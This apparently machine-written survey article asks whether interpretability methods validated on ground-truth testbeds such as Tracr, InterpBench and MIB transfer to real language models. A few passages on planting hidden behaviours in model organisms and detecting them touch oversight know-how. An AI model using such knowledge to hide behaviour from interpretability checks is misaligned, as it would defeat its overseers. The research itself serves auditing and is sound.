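# Whether interpretability results on ground-truth testbeds transfer to frontier models

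## What ground-truth testbeds are and what transfer means

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. In its mechanistic branch, researchers look for the components inside the network that cause a given behaviour and try to describe the computation those components carry out, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. They usually study large language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text. These models get their abilities from training, and no engineer wrote down how they work. This makes interpretability methods hard to test, because nobody knows the correct explanation to compare their results with.

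Researchers therefore often try a method first on a ground-truth testbed, a model or dataset whose correct answer they know because someone built or trained it in. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) treats success under such conditions as evidence to collect before relying on a method in open-ended, real-world settings. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the result transfers, meaning that it also holds on a model trained in the ordinary way. Transfer matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

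### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Much mechanistic work now uses the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through the stream, which does no processing itself. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

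Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads, which work in parallel, move information between tokens: a head takes something from the residual stream at one position and adds it to the stream at another. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately and consists of many neurons, small units that compute a weighted sum and then apply a non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, put a whole layer into one line,

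$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l,$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention heads add and $f_i^l$ is what the MLP adds. Training sets the weights, or parameters, that determine these additions. The values that come out on a particular text are the activations.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, at this ratio, the neurons that can add to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one by the middle of a 50-layer model.

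### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector as the sum of the directions of the features present. If all the directions are perpendicular, one can read each feature without interference from the others, but a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions. A network is in superposition when it represents more than $n$ features, using directions that are not all perpendicular.

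A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Three features A, B and C have directions that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, at $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, with negative results set to zero. When only A is present, the activation is $(1, 0)$ and the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0. These are exactly right, so two dimensions can represent three features without error when only one is present. When A and B are present together, the readings are ½, ½ and 0, so the right features show up at half strength. When all three are present, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme works well as long as features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time and two seldom coincide.

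Small networks can learn such arrangements through training. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

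For an interpreter this is bad news, because a single neuron may then respond to several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. In the notation of Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, it turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}h + b_{dec}$, and minimises

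$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in $h$, which pushes most of them to zero. These entries are called latents, and researchers hope that each one corresponds to one feature. On the triangle above, an SAE with three latents would ideally recover the three corners using only a cloud of points in the plane. In a language model, researchers have no known features to check the latents against, and Cirillo and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the latents include the concept a researcher is looking for.

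### Circuits, ablation and patching

Features describe what a network represents. A circuit is the subset of its components and connections that carries out a given task. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with a two-head circuit for continuing repeated text. Suppose a passage contains the name Dursley, which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". One head records at "urs" that the preceding token was "D". When "D" appears again, another head uses that record to raise the probability of "urs".

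To establish that a component belongs to a circuit, researchers have to intervene on it. In an ablation, they remove or overwrite the component's output and observe what changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some other input. Zero is the simplest, but it can push the network into a state that never arose in training, so *The Hydra Effect* (2023) prefers outputs from other real inputs. The average can also be a value the component never produces. If the component's activations lie on a circle, for example, their mean lies at the centre.

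Activation patching is more targeted. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a pair of prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. They repeat this for every component of interest. Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so the swap identifies the components that deal with *which* landmark it is, not those that handle English or geography in general.

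Copying activations from the intact prompt into an altered one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the altered prompt into the intact one tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, testing each one separately for necessity will miss both.

### Why a plausible explanation can be wrong

All these tools can give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in BERT, a language model from 2018. When they used questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the last layer were clearly about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the same neuron seemed to stand for historical events, or perhaps for sentences that open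 with a date. On novels, it seemed to stand for something different from either. If the team had used only one dataset, they would have had a clear finding and no sign that it was wrong. Random directions in the activation space also gave patterns about as often as real neurons did (82% of the time versus 80%).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects more cases of this sort. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan found apparent responses to human emotions. Similarly, several standard interpretability methods, including SAEs, extract plausible explanations from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Running a method on a randomised copy of the network is an easy way to catch some of these errors.

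It does not catch all of them, because several explanations may fit a *trained* network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of these could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 different ways on average. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. These are toy networks, and the count fell when the team trained one network on several functions at once, so there may be fewer rival explanations for a language model, which has thousands of tasks to perform. Still,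 the result weakens the case for accepting an explanation because it predicts what the network does. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that researchers have commonly reported hypotheses as though they were conclusions.

### Three kinds of testbed

Ground truth offers a way out, and researchers have produced it in three ways.

One approach is to make a network run a known algorithm. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) is a compiler that computes a transformer's weights directly from a human-written program, and the InterpBench collection contains transformers trained to imitate such programs. Researchers then know both the algorithm and where in the network each step happens. They need both because, as the XOR result shows, a network trained only to give the right outputs could be computing them in many different ways.

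Another approach is to skip the network and generate synthetic activations. The researcher picks a set of feature directions, decides how often each feature occurs, adds up the directions and gives the resulting vectors to an SAE, then checks the SAE's latents against the list. Both this approach and the toy models of superposition start from synthetic data because nobody has a list of the true features of a real model. The drawback is that the data contain only what the designer assumed. Elhage and colleagues assumed that features are sparse, that they outnumber the neurons and that they differ in importance. These assumptions are reasonable, but they were not measured in a language model.

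The last approach is to plant a fact or behaviour in a large, ordinary language model by further training. Researchers call the result a model organism. (Sharkey and colleagues use the term differently, for any network that many groups study in depth, as biologists study fruit flies.) This is the most realistic of the three approaches, but it provides the least ground truth, because the experimenters know what they planted but not how the network stores it. They can score whether a method uncovers the behaviour, but can say little about whether it identified the mechanism correctly. The realism is also disputed, because *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how easily methods expose a behaviour depends strongly on how the experimenters trained it in.

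### What can transfer

The claim that testbed results transfer can mean three things. It can mean that a phenomenon seen in a testbed, such as superposition or the two-head circuit for repeated text, also occurs in large models. It can mean that a method's absolute score stays the same, so that a method that finds 90% of a known circuit will also find 90% of an unknown one. Or it can mean that the ranking of methods stays the same, so that the best method on the testbed is also the best elsewhere.

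Scores and rankings can come apart in both directions, as these invented figures show (1.00 is a perfect score).

| Method | Testbed | Language model 1 | Language model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| R | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

On model 1, every method scores 0.35 lower than on the testbed, and the ranking stays the same. On model 2, the average score is 0.83, the same as on the testbed, but the ranking is reversed. A researcher choosing a tool needs the ranking to transfer. But a company that wants to infer from an unsuccessful search that its model has no hidden behaviour needs the absolute score to transfer, because even the best of the three methods could miss most of what is there.

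Any such comparison can mislead in two ways. First, a real model has no answer key, so the right-hand columns of a real table would have to contain a substitute, such as how well a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. A mismatch may come from the substitute rather than the method. Second, agreement between short rankings is weak evidence, because three methods have only six possible orders and two random rankings will match one time in six.

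Transfer might fail for several reasons. Tracr gives every variable its own perpendicular subspace, so a method that succeeds there may fail when features overlap. Weights that come from a compiler, or from an unusual training procedure, may be too unlike those that ordinary training produces. Large models may have properties that no small network shows. If a large model contains spare components that take over when a researcher removes one, ablation may not identify the component that was originally responsible for the behaviour. Narrow training on one fact or behaviour could also leave traces that make it easier to find than anything a model learns in ordinary training.

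Which models count as frontier models changes over time. GPT-3 was one in 2020. In December 2026, the frontier consists of the newest flagship models from a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies don't release the weights of those models, and patching, ablation and SAEs all require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers have to study other models. Sharkey and colleagues observed in 2025 that mechanistic research typically studies models smaller than those at the frontier. Most of the evidence on transfer comes from models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and some comes from much smaller ones. Even if a result transfers cleanly from a testbed to a 70-billion-parameter model, the same experiment cannot test whether it also transfers to frontier models.

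## Compiled programs and the trained models that imitate them

Researchers first translated programs directly into weights to build networks that run known algorithms. These networks ran the algorithms correctly, but their weights looked nothing like those of trained models, so later work tried to train networks to run the same algorithms. The trained weights look more natural, but it is less clear that these networks work the way naturally trained ones do.

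### From a program to weights

Researchers write the programs in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. RASP contains only operations that a transformer can carry out. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Two other operations, "select" and "aggregate", together move information between positions, as an attention head does. Select marks which positions each position reads from, and aggregate averages the values at the marked positions. If the values are 10, 20 and 30 and select marks the first two for some position, aggregate outputs 15 at that position.

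The main example for the Tracr compiler is a program that reports, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It has three steps:

1. Set a variable, `is_x`, to 1 where the token is x and to 0 elsewhere.
2. Let each position select itself and every earlier position.
3. Average `is_x` over the selected positions.

On the input "x a c x", the first step gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the averages are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½.

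To compile the program, Tracr works out which values each variable can take, turns each operation into a ready-made block of weights, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each value is computed before it is needed. Step 1 becomes an MLP, and steps 2 and 3 become one attention head. Because a transformer layer begins with attention and ends with an MLP, the model has an attention part before step 1 and an MLP after step 3 that do nothing. The residual stream has 14 dimensions: twelve hold the input (the tokens, their positions and a constant), one holds `is_x` and one holds the answer.

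Each variable keeps its own dimensions through the whole network, even if only one layer uses them, so there is no superposition. Most weights are zero because each block reads and writes only a few dimensions. The attention heads are also artificial, because Tracr multiplies their scores by 100 so that each head spreads its attention almost evenly over the selected tokens and gives almost none to the rest. A researcher can read a variable from one or a few coordinates. Lindner and colleagues warn that an interpretability tool might exploit this, and they regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

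Writing RASP programs is slow, so Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to have language models write them for *TracrBench*. GPT-4-turbo got 57 of 101 test programs right, mostly the easy ones, and people wrote the rest. The dataset has 121 programs with their compiled weights. Most use between three and ten RASP functions, and the largest compiled models have 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the dataset for testing methods but not for developing them, because the weights are so unlike trained ones. They reason that any method able to interpret trained transformers should also work on these simpler ones. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, since a method might rely on some property that real models have and compiled ones lack.

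### What happened when Tracr models were compressed

One way to make a compiled model more realistic is to compress it into fewer dimensions. Lindner and colleagues froze all of a model's weights and trained a single matrix to map its residual stream into a smaller space while preserving the model's output and its intermediate results at every layer.

The token-counting model shrank from 14 dimensions to six with almost no loss of performance. At eight dimensions, the matrix mostly kept separate directions for the variables the task needs, discarded the tokens a, b and c, and stored the position variables in overlapping directions. This pattern was expected from the toy models of superposition, and here it appeared in a transformer that carries out a multi-step algorithm.

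The result was different for a second program, which sorts numbers. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 means the same direction. The difference came from how the models represented one variable, the position each number should move to. The compiled model had a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed model apparently used the size of a single number. The ground truth was therefore already wrong for this variable, even though training had changed only one matrix and explicitly penalized departures from the original. Compression also doesn't change the network's structure, so any component that was entirely zero stays zero.

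### Training a network to follow a program

The alternative is to start with an ordinary, randomly initialised network and train it to have the program's internal structure. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) proposed a method for this, interchange intervention training (IIT), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They wanted networks that generalise better and are easier to interpret, and others later used IIT to make testbeds.

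The experimenter first assigns each variable in the program to a part of the network, such as an attention head. Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Both the program and the network process the base, but one variable in the program, and the part of the network assigned to it, take the values they have on the source. This is activation patching used as a training exercise. The network has to give the same answer as the program:

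$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(C,b,s,V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N,b,s,\Pi(V))\big).$$

Here $C$ is the program, $N$ is the network, $V$ is a variable, and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network assigned to $V$. The output after the swap is $\mathrm{IntInv}$.

For example, a program can add three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, by first computing $u = a + b$ and then $u + c$. Suppose the base input is (2, 3, 4) and the source input is (6, 1, 5). On the source, $u$ is 7. If we put that value into the program while it processes the base, it returns 7 + 4 = 11. The network is therefore trained to output 11 when its head for $u$ receives the activation from the source, even though the base sums to 9 and the source to 12.

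Suppose the network has instead learned to compute $b + c$ in that head and add $a$ afterwards. It still gets every ordinary sum right. After the swap, however, the head carries 1 + 5 = 6, and the network adds 2 and returns 8. Training on the resulting squared error of 9 pushes the network towards the intended order of addition.

Geiger and colleagues show the same gap in a tiny network for logical AND, which outputs "true" only if both inputs are true. The network gave the correct output for all four possible inputs, but its output differed from the program's on six of 32 possible swaps, an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%. One training update fixed all six. They prove that if the training loss reaches zero, the program correctly predicts the effect of every swap.

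That guarantee covers only the parts of the network that have a variable assigned to them. In the addition example, one spare head could add $a$ to the answer while another subtracts it again. Swapping $u$ would never reveal this, because the two contributions always cancel. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore added a term that also swaps activations in a spare node $U$ and requires the answer to stay the same:

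$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(N,b,s,U)\big),$$

where $y_b$ is the right answer for the base. If the first spare head now receives $a = 6$ from the source, while the second still subtracts 2, the network returns 13 instead of 9, and the new term penalises it. Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) combines this term with the IIT loss and an ordinary loss for right answers on unaltered inputs.

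The first version of the procedure swapped one spare node at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that two spare heads might therefore do the same job, with a later MLP discarding the output of whichever one had been swapped. They instead gave each spare node a 50% chance of being swapped at every step, so sometimes all of them are swapped together. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the models they added later.

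### InterpBench

InterpBench, the collection that came out of this work, grew from 17 models in its first version to 86 in the latest. Gupta and colleagues count 85 that follow Tracr programs, 59 of them from TracrBench. The other model performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to" with the name Anna. Its circuit is a simplified version of one that researchers had proposed for GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters. The InterpBench models are far smaller. The IOI model has six layers and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Most of the models took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics card.

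SIIT succeeded on the main measure. Gupta and colleagues used it to train the 16 original Tracr-based models until they passed every swap in the validation data, for both assigned and spare nodes. In models trained with plain IIT, many nodes outside the circuit still affected the answer.

To test whether the models were realistic, they also trained "natural" networks on the same tasks using only the correct answers. For the token-counting task, they compared the distributions of weights in one MLP matrix using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. They also ran ACDC, a circuit-finding method, on both kinds of network at various settings, overwrote everything it left out of the circuit, and measured the remaining accuracy. They then correlated the models' accuracies with those of the natural networks, averaging over five tasks.

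| Model | Weight divergence from natural | Correlation with natural under ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

By both measures, SIIT models are much closer to natural networks than compiled models are. Plain IIT models are slightly closer still, although IIT fails to confine the computation to the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between SIIT and IIT too small to support a conclusion, but the IIT result does show that a network can score well on these measures without having the intended circuit.

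They then used the 16 models to compare five circuit-finding methods:

- ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose removal makes little difference.
- Subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. It comes in a version for nodes and one for edges, the connections between nodes.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the importance of all edges at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes.
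- EAP with integrated gradients averages several such estimates to make them more accurate.

The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if a method ranks every true edge above every false one and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random. ACDC did significantly better than node-level subnetwork probing ($p \approx 0.0004$), although an earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits identified by hand, had found the two about equally good. ACDC's advantage over edge-level subnetwork probing was statistically significant but very small. Its difference from EAP with integrated gradients was not significant, and plain EAP came last.

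The training procedure may have contributed to that ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in the SIIT models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores, and suggested this as a reason why EAP and subnetwork probing did badly. They also argue that a method which fails on these models will not give faithful results on large language models, but a method that does badly because of unusually small gradients might do better on a model without them.

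### Would ordinary training produce these circuits?

Similar weight histograms are weak evidence of a similar mechanism. A histogram records how often each value occurs in a matrix, but not where. Shuffling the matrix's entries would destroy what it computes without changing the histogram.

Work by Weiss and colleagues also gives direct evidence that ordinary training often produces a different algorithm from the one a programmer would write. They trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had RASP programs, giving each network the number of layers and heads that its program required. The best network for each task reached between 96% and 100% accuracy. Yet the attention patterns matched the program on only one task, counting how often each token occurs in an input with a start marker. They matched partly for reversing a sequence and not at all for the other six tasks. The sorting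 program needs two layers, but networks with one layer reached 99% accuracy on average. They seem to have used the small alphabet to count each token and work out the sorted order from the counts.

Weiss and colleagues then added a loss that rewarded networks for matching the program's attention patterns. On three of the tasks where the patterns had not matched, including sorting, the networks now learned patterns similar to the program's and were still more than 99% accurate. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses SIIT to plant several different mechanisms for the same task. Successfully planting an algorithm therefore shows that a transformer can run it, but not that gradient descent would have found it.

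The planted circuits are also unusually easy to tell apart from the rest of the model. In InterpBench's IOI model, replacing the activation of a typical circuit node changed the answer 99% of the time, while replacing nodes outside the circuit had almost no effect. Gupta and colleagues made the same measurement on GPT-2 small, leaving out the first MLP because its status in the proposed circuit is unclear. Replacing a circuit node there changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for other nodes, and some nodes outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. The two models aren't quite comparable, because each part of the planted circuit has a whole layer to itself. Still, Gupta and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that the computation in GPT-2 small is more spread out or more redundant.

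SIIT is designed to discourage such redundancy. In the addition example, a backup head that recomputed $a + b$ from the original input would pull the answer from 11 back towards 9 after a swap, and training would penalise this. But in language models, later components sometimes compensate in this way for the loss of earlier ones, so a method could do very well on InterpBench and still overlook backups in a real model.

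The spare nodes are not completely inert either. The strictness term lets them shift the answer by an amount that is the same for every input. When Gupta and colleagues set single nodes to zero, some spare nodes had large effects. In the model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median spare node changed 75% of the answers. They also kept only the circuit and replaced all other nodes with their average activations. Accuracy then ranged from 0% to 100% across the 16 models. It was 63% for a model that copies its input and 0% for the token-counting model. The zero partly reflects a strict scoring rule, which counted any deviation of 0.05 or more as an error. But even with a tolerance of 0.25, on an answer between 0 and 1, 16% of answers were wrong. Some of these effects may come from the ablations themselves, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits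 may not be entirely correct.

That makes a failed test hard to interpret. Anders and Garriga-Alonso planned to train SAEs on models of this kind and asked what it would mean if the latents did not match the planted variables. The SAE might have failed, or it might accurately represent a network in which SIIT had not worked as intended.

### Larger models and other routes

The collection has 86 models, but many of them are similar. Many of the tasks apply a fixed function to each number separately, such as squaring it or checking whether it is prime, and a single MLP can store the answers as a lookup table. Anders and Garriga-Alonso described some of the first 17 tasks as pure memorisation and considered five of the 17 the most robust. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, counted 84 models based on programs and two for IOI. They set aside 48 of the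 84 because their circuits were identical to those of eight others, and one more because the released model was defective. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which uses 84 of the circuits to test whether AI agents can explain them, lists 163 components, or about two per circuit.

Adding harder programs has not been easy. Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 more candidates from TracrBench, and eight were usable. In 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce the program's behaviour, and one program did not compile in time. The 30 candidates may well have been among the more difficult programs, since InterpBench already included 59 of TracrBench's 121.

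Researchers have made some progress on size and complexity. The models in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* have up to six layers and residual streams of up to 2,048 dimensions. They are as wide as some language models with over a billion parameters, but much shallower. For *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, training an IOI model as small as InterpBench's took 70 hours on one H100 chip. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained networks in which several known circuits run through the same MLP, hoping that its neurons would each serve unrelated purposes, as they do in language models, but they ran out of time to check. All of these networks perform one or a few narrow tasks. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) instead uses InterpBench tasks alongside circuits proposed for GPT-2 small, a real language model whose true circuits are not known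 for certain.

Two recent projects train models on ordinary data and build transparency into the architecture or the training, without planting an algorithm. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents 35 natural-language models in which a fixed number of neurons fire on each pass. Researchers can compare an SAE's latents with the neurons that were active, but nobody specified in advance what those neurons compute. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with nearly all their weights at zero. Their circuits are about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss, and many of their neurons correspond to simple concepts, such as how deeply a list is nested. But training them is extremely inefficient, and according to the paper, such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

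## Circuit-finding methods ranked on a planted circuit and on real language models

The most direct test of whether a ranking of methods transfers is to run the same methods on a model with a planted circuit and on ordinary language models, as Mueller and colleagues did in 2025 for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). Their model with the planted circuit is a small SIIT-trained network that performs indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task. The ordinary models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all much smaller than frontier models.

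### How the methods score an edge

Most circuit-finding methods score every edge and keep the highest-scoring ones. Like activation patching, they usually need pairs of prompts, such as one in which Tom gives Anna the bag and a counterfactual in which Anna gives it to Tom.

Edge activation patching measures each edge's effect exactly by patching one edge at a time and recording how much the model's preference for the right name falls. This takes a separate run for each edge, and GPT-2 Small has more than ten thousand.

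Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together from gradients. If $a$ is an edge's value on the original prompt, $a'$ its value on the counterfactual one, and $m$ the model's preference for the right name, then

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

EAP's estimate goes wrong when the effect levels off. Suppose $m$ rises one-for-one with the edge's value $a$ until $a = 1$ and then stays flat, and that $a$ is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Patching would lower $m$ by 1, but the gradient at $a = 3$ is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over the whole path from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 for a third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the estimate is −3 × ⅓ = −1, which matches the effect of patching. One version of EAP-IG interpolates the model's inputs between the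 two prompts, and another interpolates the activations.

Information flow routes score an edge by its share of the receiving component's input, so the scores of all edges into a component add up to 1 (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*). Learned masks, as in subnetwork probing, give every edge a trainable weight between 0 (fully replaced) and 1 (fully kept).

The replacement value can be taken from the counterfactual prompt, averaged over many prompts or, in optimal ablation, set to the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

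### AUROC and circuit-model distance

The planted model's true circuit is known, so MIB scores methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

For the real models, MIB measures how well circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Let $m$ now be the difference between the model's raw scores for the two candidate names. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

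$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the difference after every edge has its counterfactual value. If the full model favours the right name by 4, the fully patched model favours the wrong one by 4, and the circuit favours the right one by 2, then $f$ is 6/8, or 0.75.

The evaluation builds circuits of increasing size, starting at 0.1% of the model, and plots $f$ against size. Circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between this curve and the line $f = 1$, so lower is better. A random ranking scores about 0.75 because its circuits hardly work until they contain half of the edges. The first half of the curve contributes an area of 0.5, and a straight line from there to the full model adds 0.25.

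Circuit sizes below 10% take up only a tenth of the horizontal axis, so CMD mostly reflects large circuits. AUROC depends on where a method ranks the true edges, which may be only a few percent of all edges.

### The two rankings

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists most of the IOI scores below. The exact patching scores come from MIB's original table.

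| Method (replacement value) | Planted circuit, AUROC ↑ | GPT-2 Small, CMD ↓ | Qwen-2.5, CMD ↓ | Gemma-2, CMD ↓ | Llama-3.1, CMD ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching (counterfactual) | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP (mean) | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP (counterfactual) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP (optimal) | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
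| EAP-IG, inputs (counterfactual) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, activations (counterfactual) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching does worse than random on the planted circuit and poorly on Qwen, but it has the best score on GPT-2. EAP with mean replacement comes second on the planted circuit but does badly on GPT-2.

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the disagreement. It is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. In the order of the table, leaving out the random baseline, the six methods rank 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 on the planted circuit and 6, 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 on Qwen. The squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is

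$$1 - \frac{6 \times 20}{6 \times (6^2 - 1)} = 0.43.$$

With tied methods sharing an average rank, the other correlations follow in the same way.

| Comparison | Six methods | Without exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| Planted circuit and GPT-2 | −0.58 | −0.22 |
| Planted circuit and Qwen | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 and Qwen | −0.03 | 0.78 |

The full comparison has ten non-random methods. The other four are information flow routes, a learned mask and two methods that score whole components instead of edges. Across all ten, the correlations are about 0 between the planted circuit and GPT-2, 0.65 between the planted circuit and Qwen, and 0.47 between the two real models. Leaving out exact patching raises the correlation between the planted circuit and GPT-2 to about 0.35.

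These correlations are fragile. With ten methods, a correlation has to reach about ±0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and with six, about ±0.89. Including a few methods that do badly everywhere can also make the rankings agree, even if the order of the good methods is random. Exact patching ranks first on GPT-2 by a CMD of only 0.01, and published results for the same method can differ by that much. For EAP-IG (inputs) on that model, Mondorf and colleagues report a CMD of 0.02, while Arad and colleagues report 0.03. Treating exact patching as tied with the three methods at 0.03 changes the correlation from −0.58 to −0.37.

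The best method on the planted circuit, EAP-IG on activations, also did well on the real models. It was first or tied for first on three of them and 0.01 behind on GPT-2. But the runner-up on the planted circuit, EAP with mean replacement, was the worst of the gradient methods on Qwen, Gemma and Llama and nearly the worst on GPT-2.

### Why the rankings differ

The rankings may differ because they use different scores. Tan and colleagues reran five established methods on 16 planted circuits and calculated both kinds of score for the same models. ACDC came first on both. But edge-level subnetwork probing was fourth by average AUROC and second by CMD, while plain EAP was third by AUROC and last by CMD. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.5, so changing the score can reorder methods considerably even on the same models.

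Neither score measures how much of the circuit a method has found. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, EAP-IG had a median AUROC of 0.975 across all thresholds. When they allowed it no more edges than the true circuit has, it recovered a median of 58% of the true edges. In the median model, only 5.7% of edges belong to the circuit, so a method can rank most false edges low and still rank enough of them high to displace true ones. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 16 InterpBench cases, where missed edges accounted for 72% of EAP's errors and 75% of EAP-IG's.

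A circuit can also score well on behaviour while containing the wrong components. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tests six algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 Small. The circuit with perfect faithfulness under zero ablation shared no attention heads with the circuit researchers had identified by hand. The circuit with the largest overlap contained two thirds of those heads, but its faithfulness was only 0.22. However, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cautions that hand-identified circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and miss important ones, so they are not a dependable reference.

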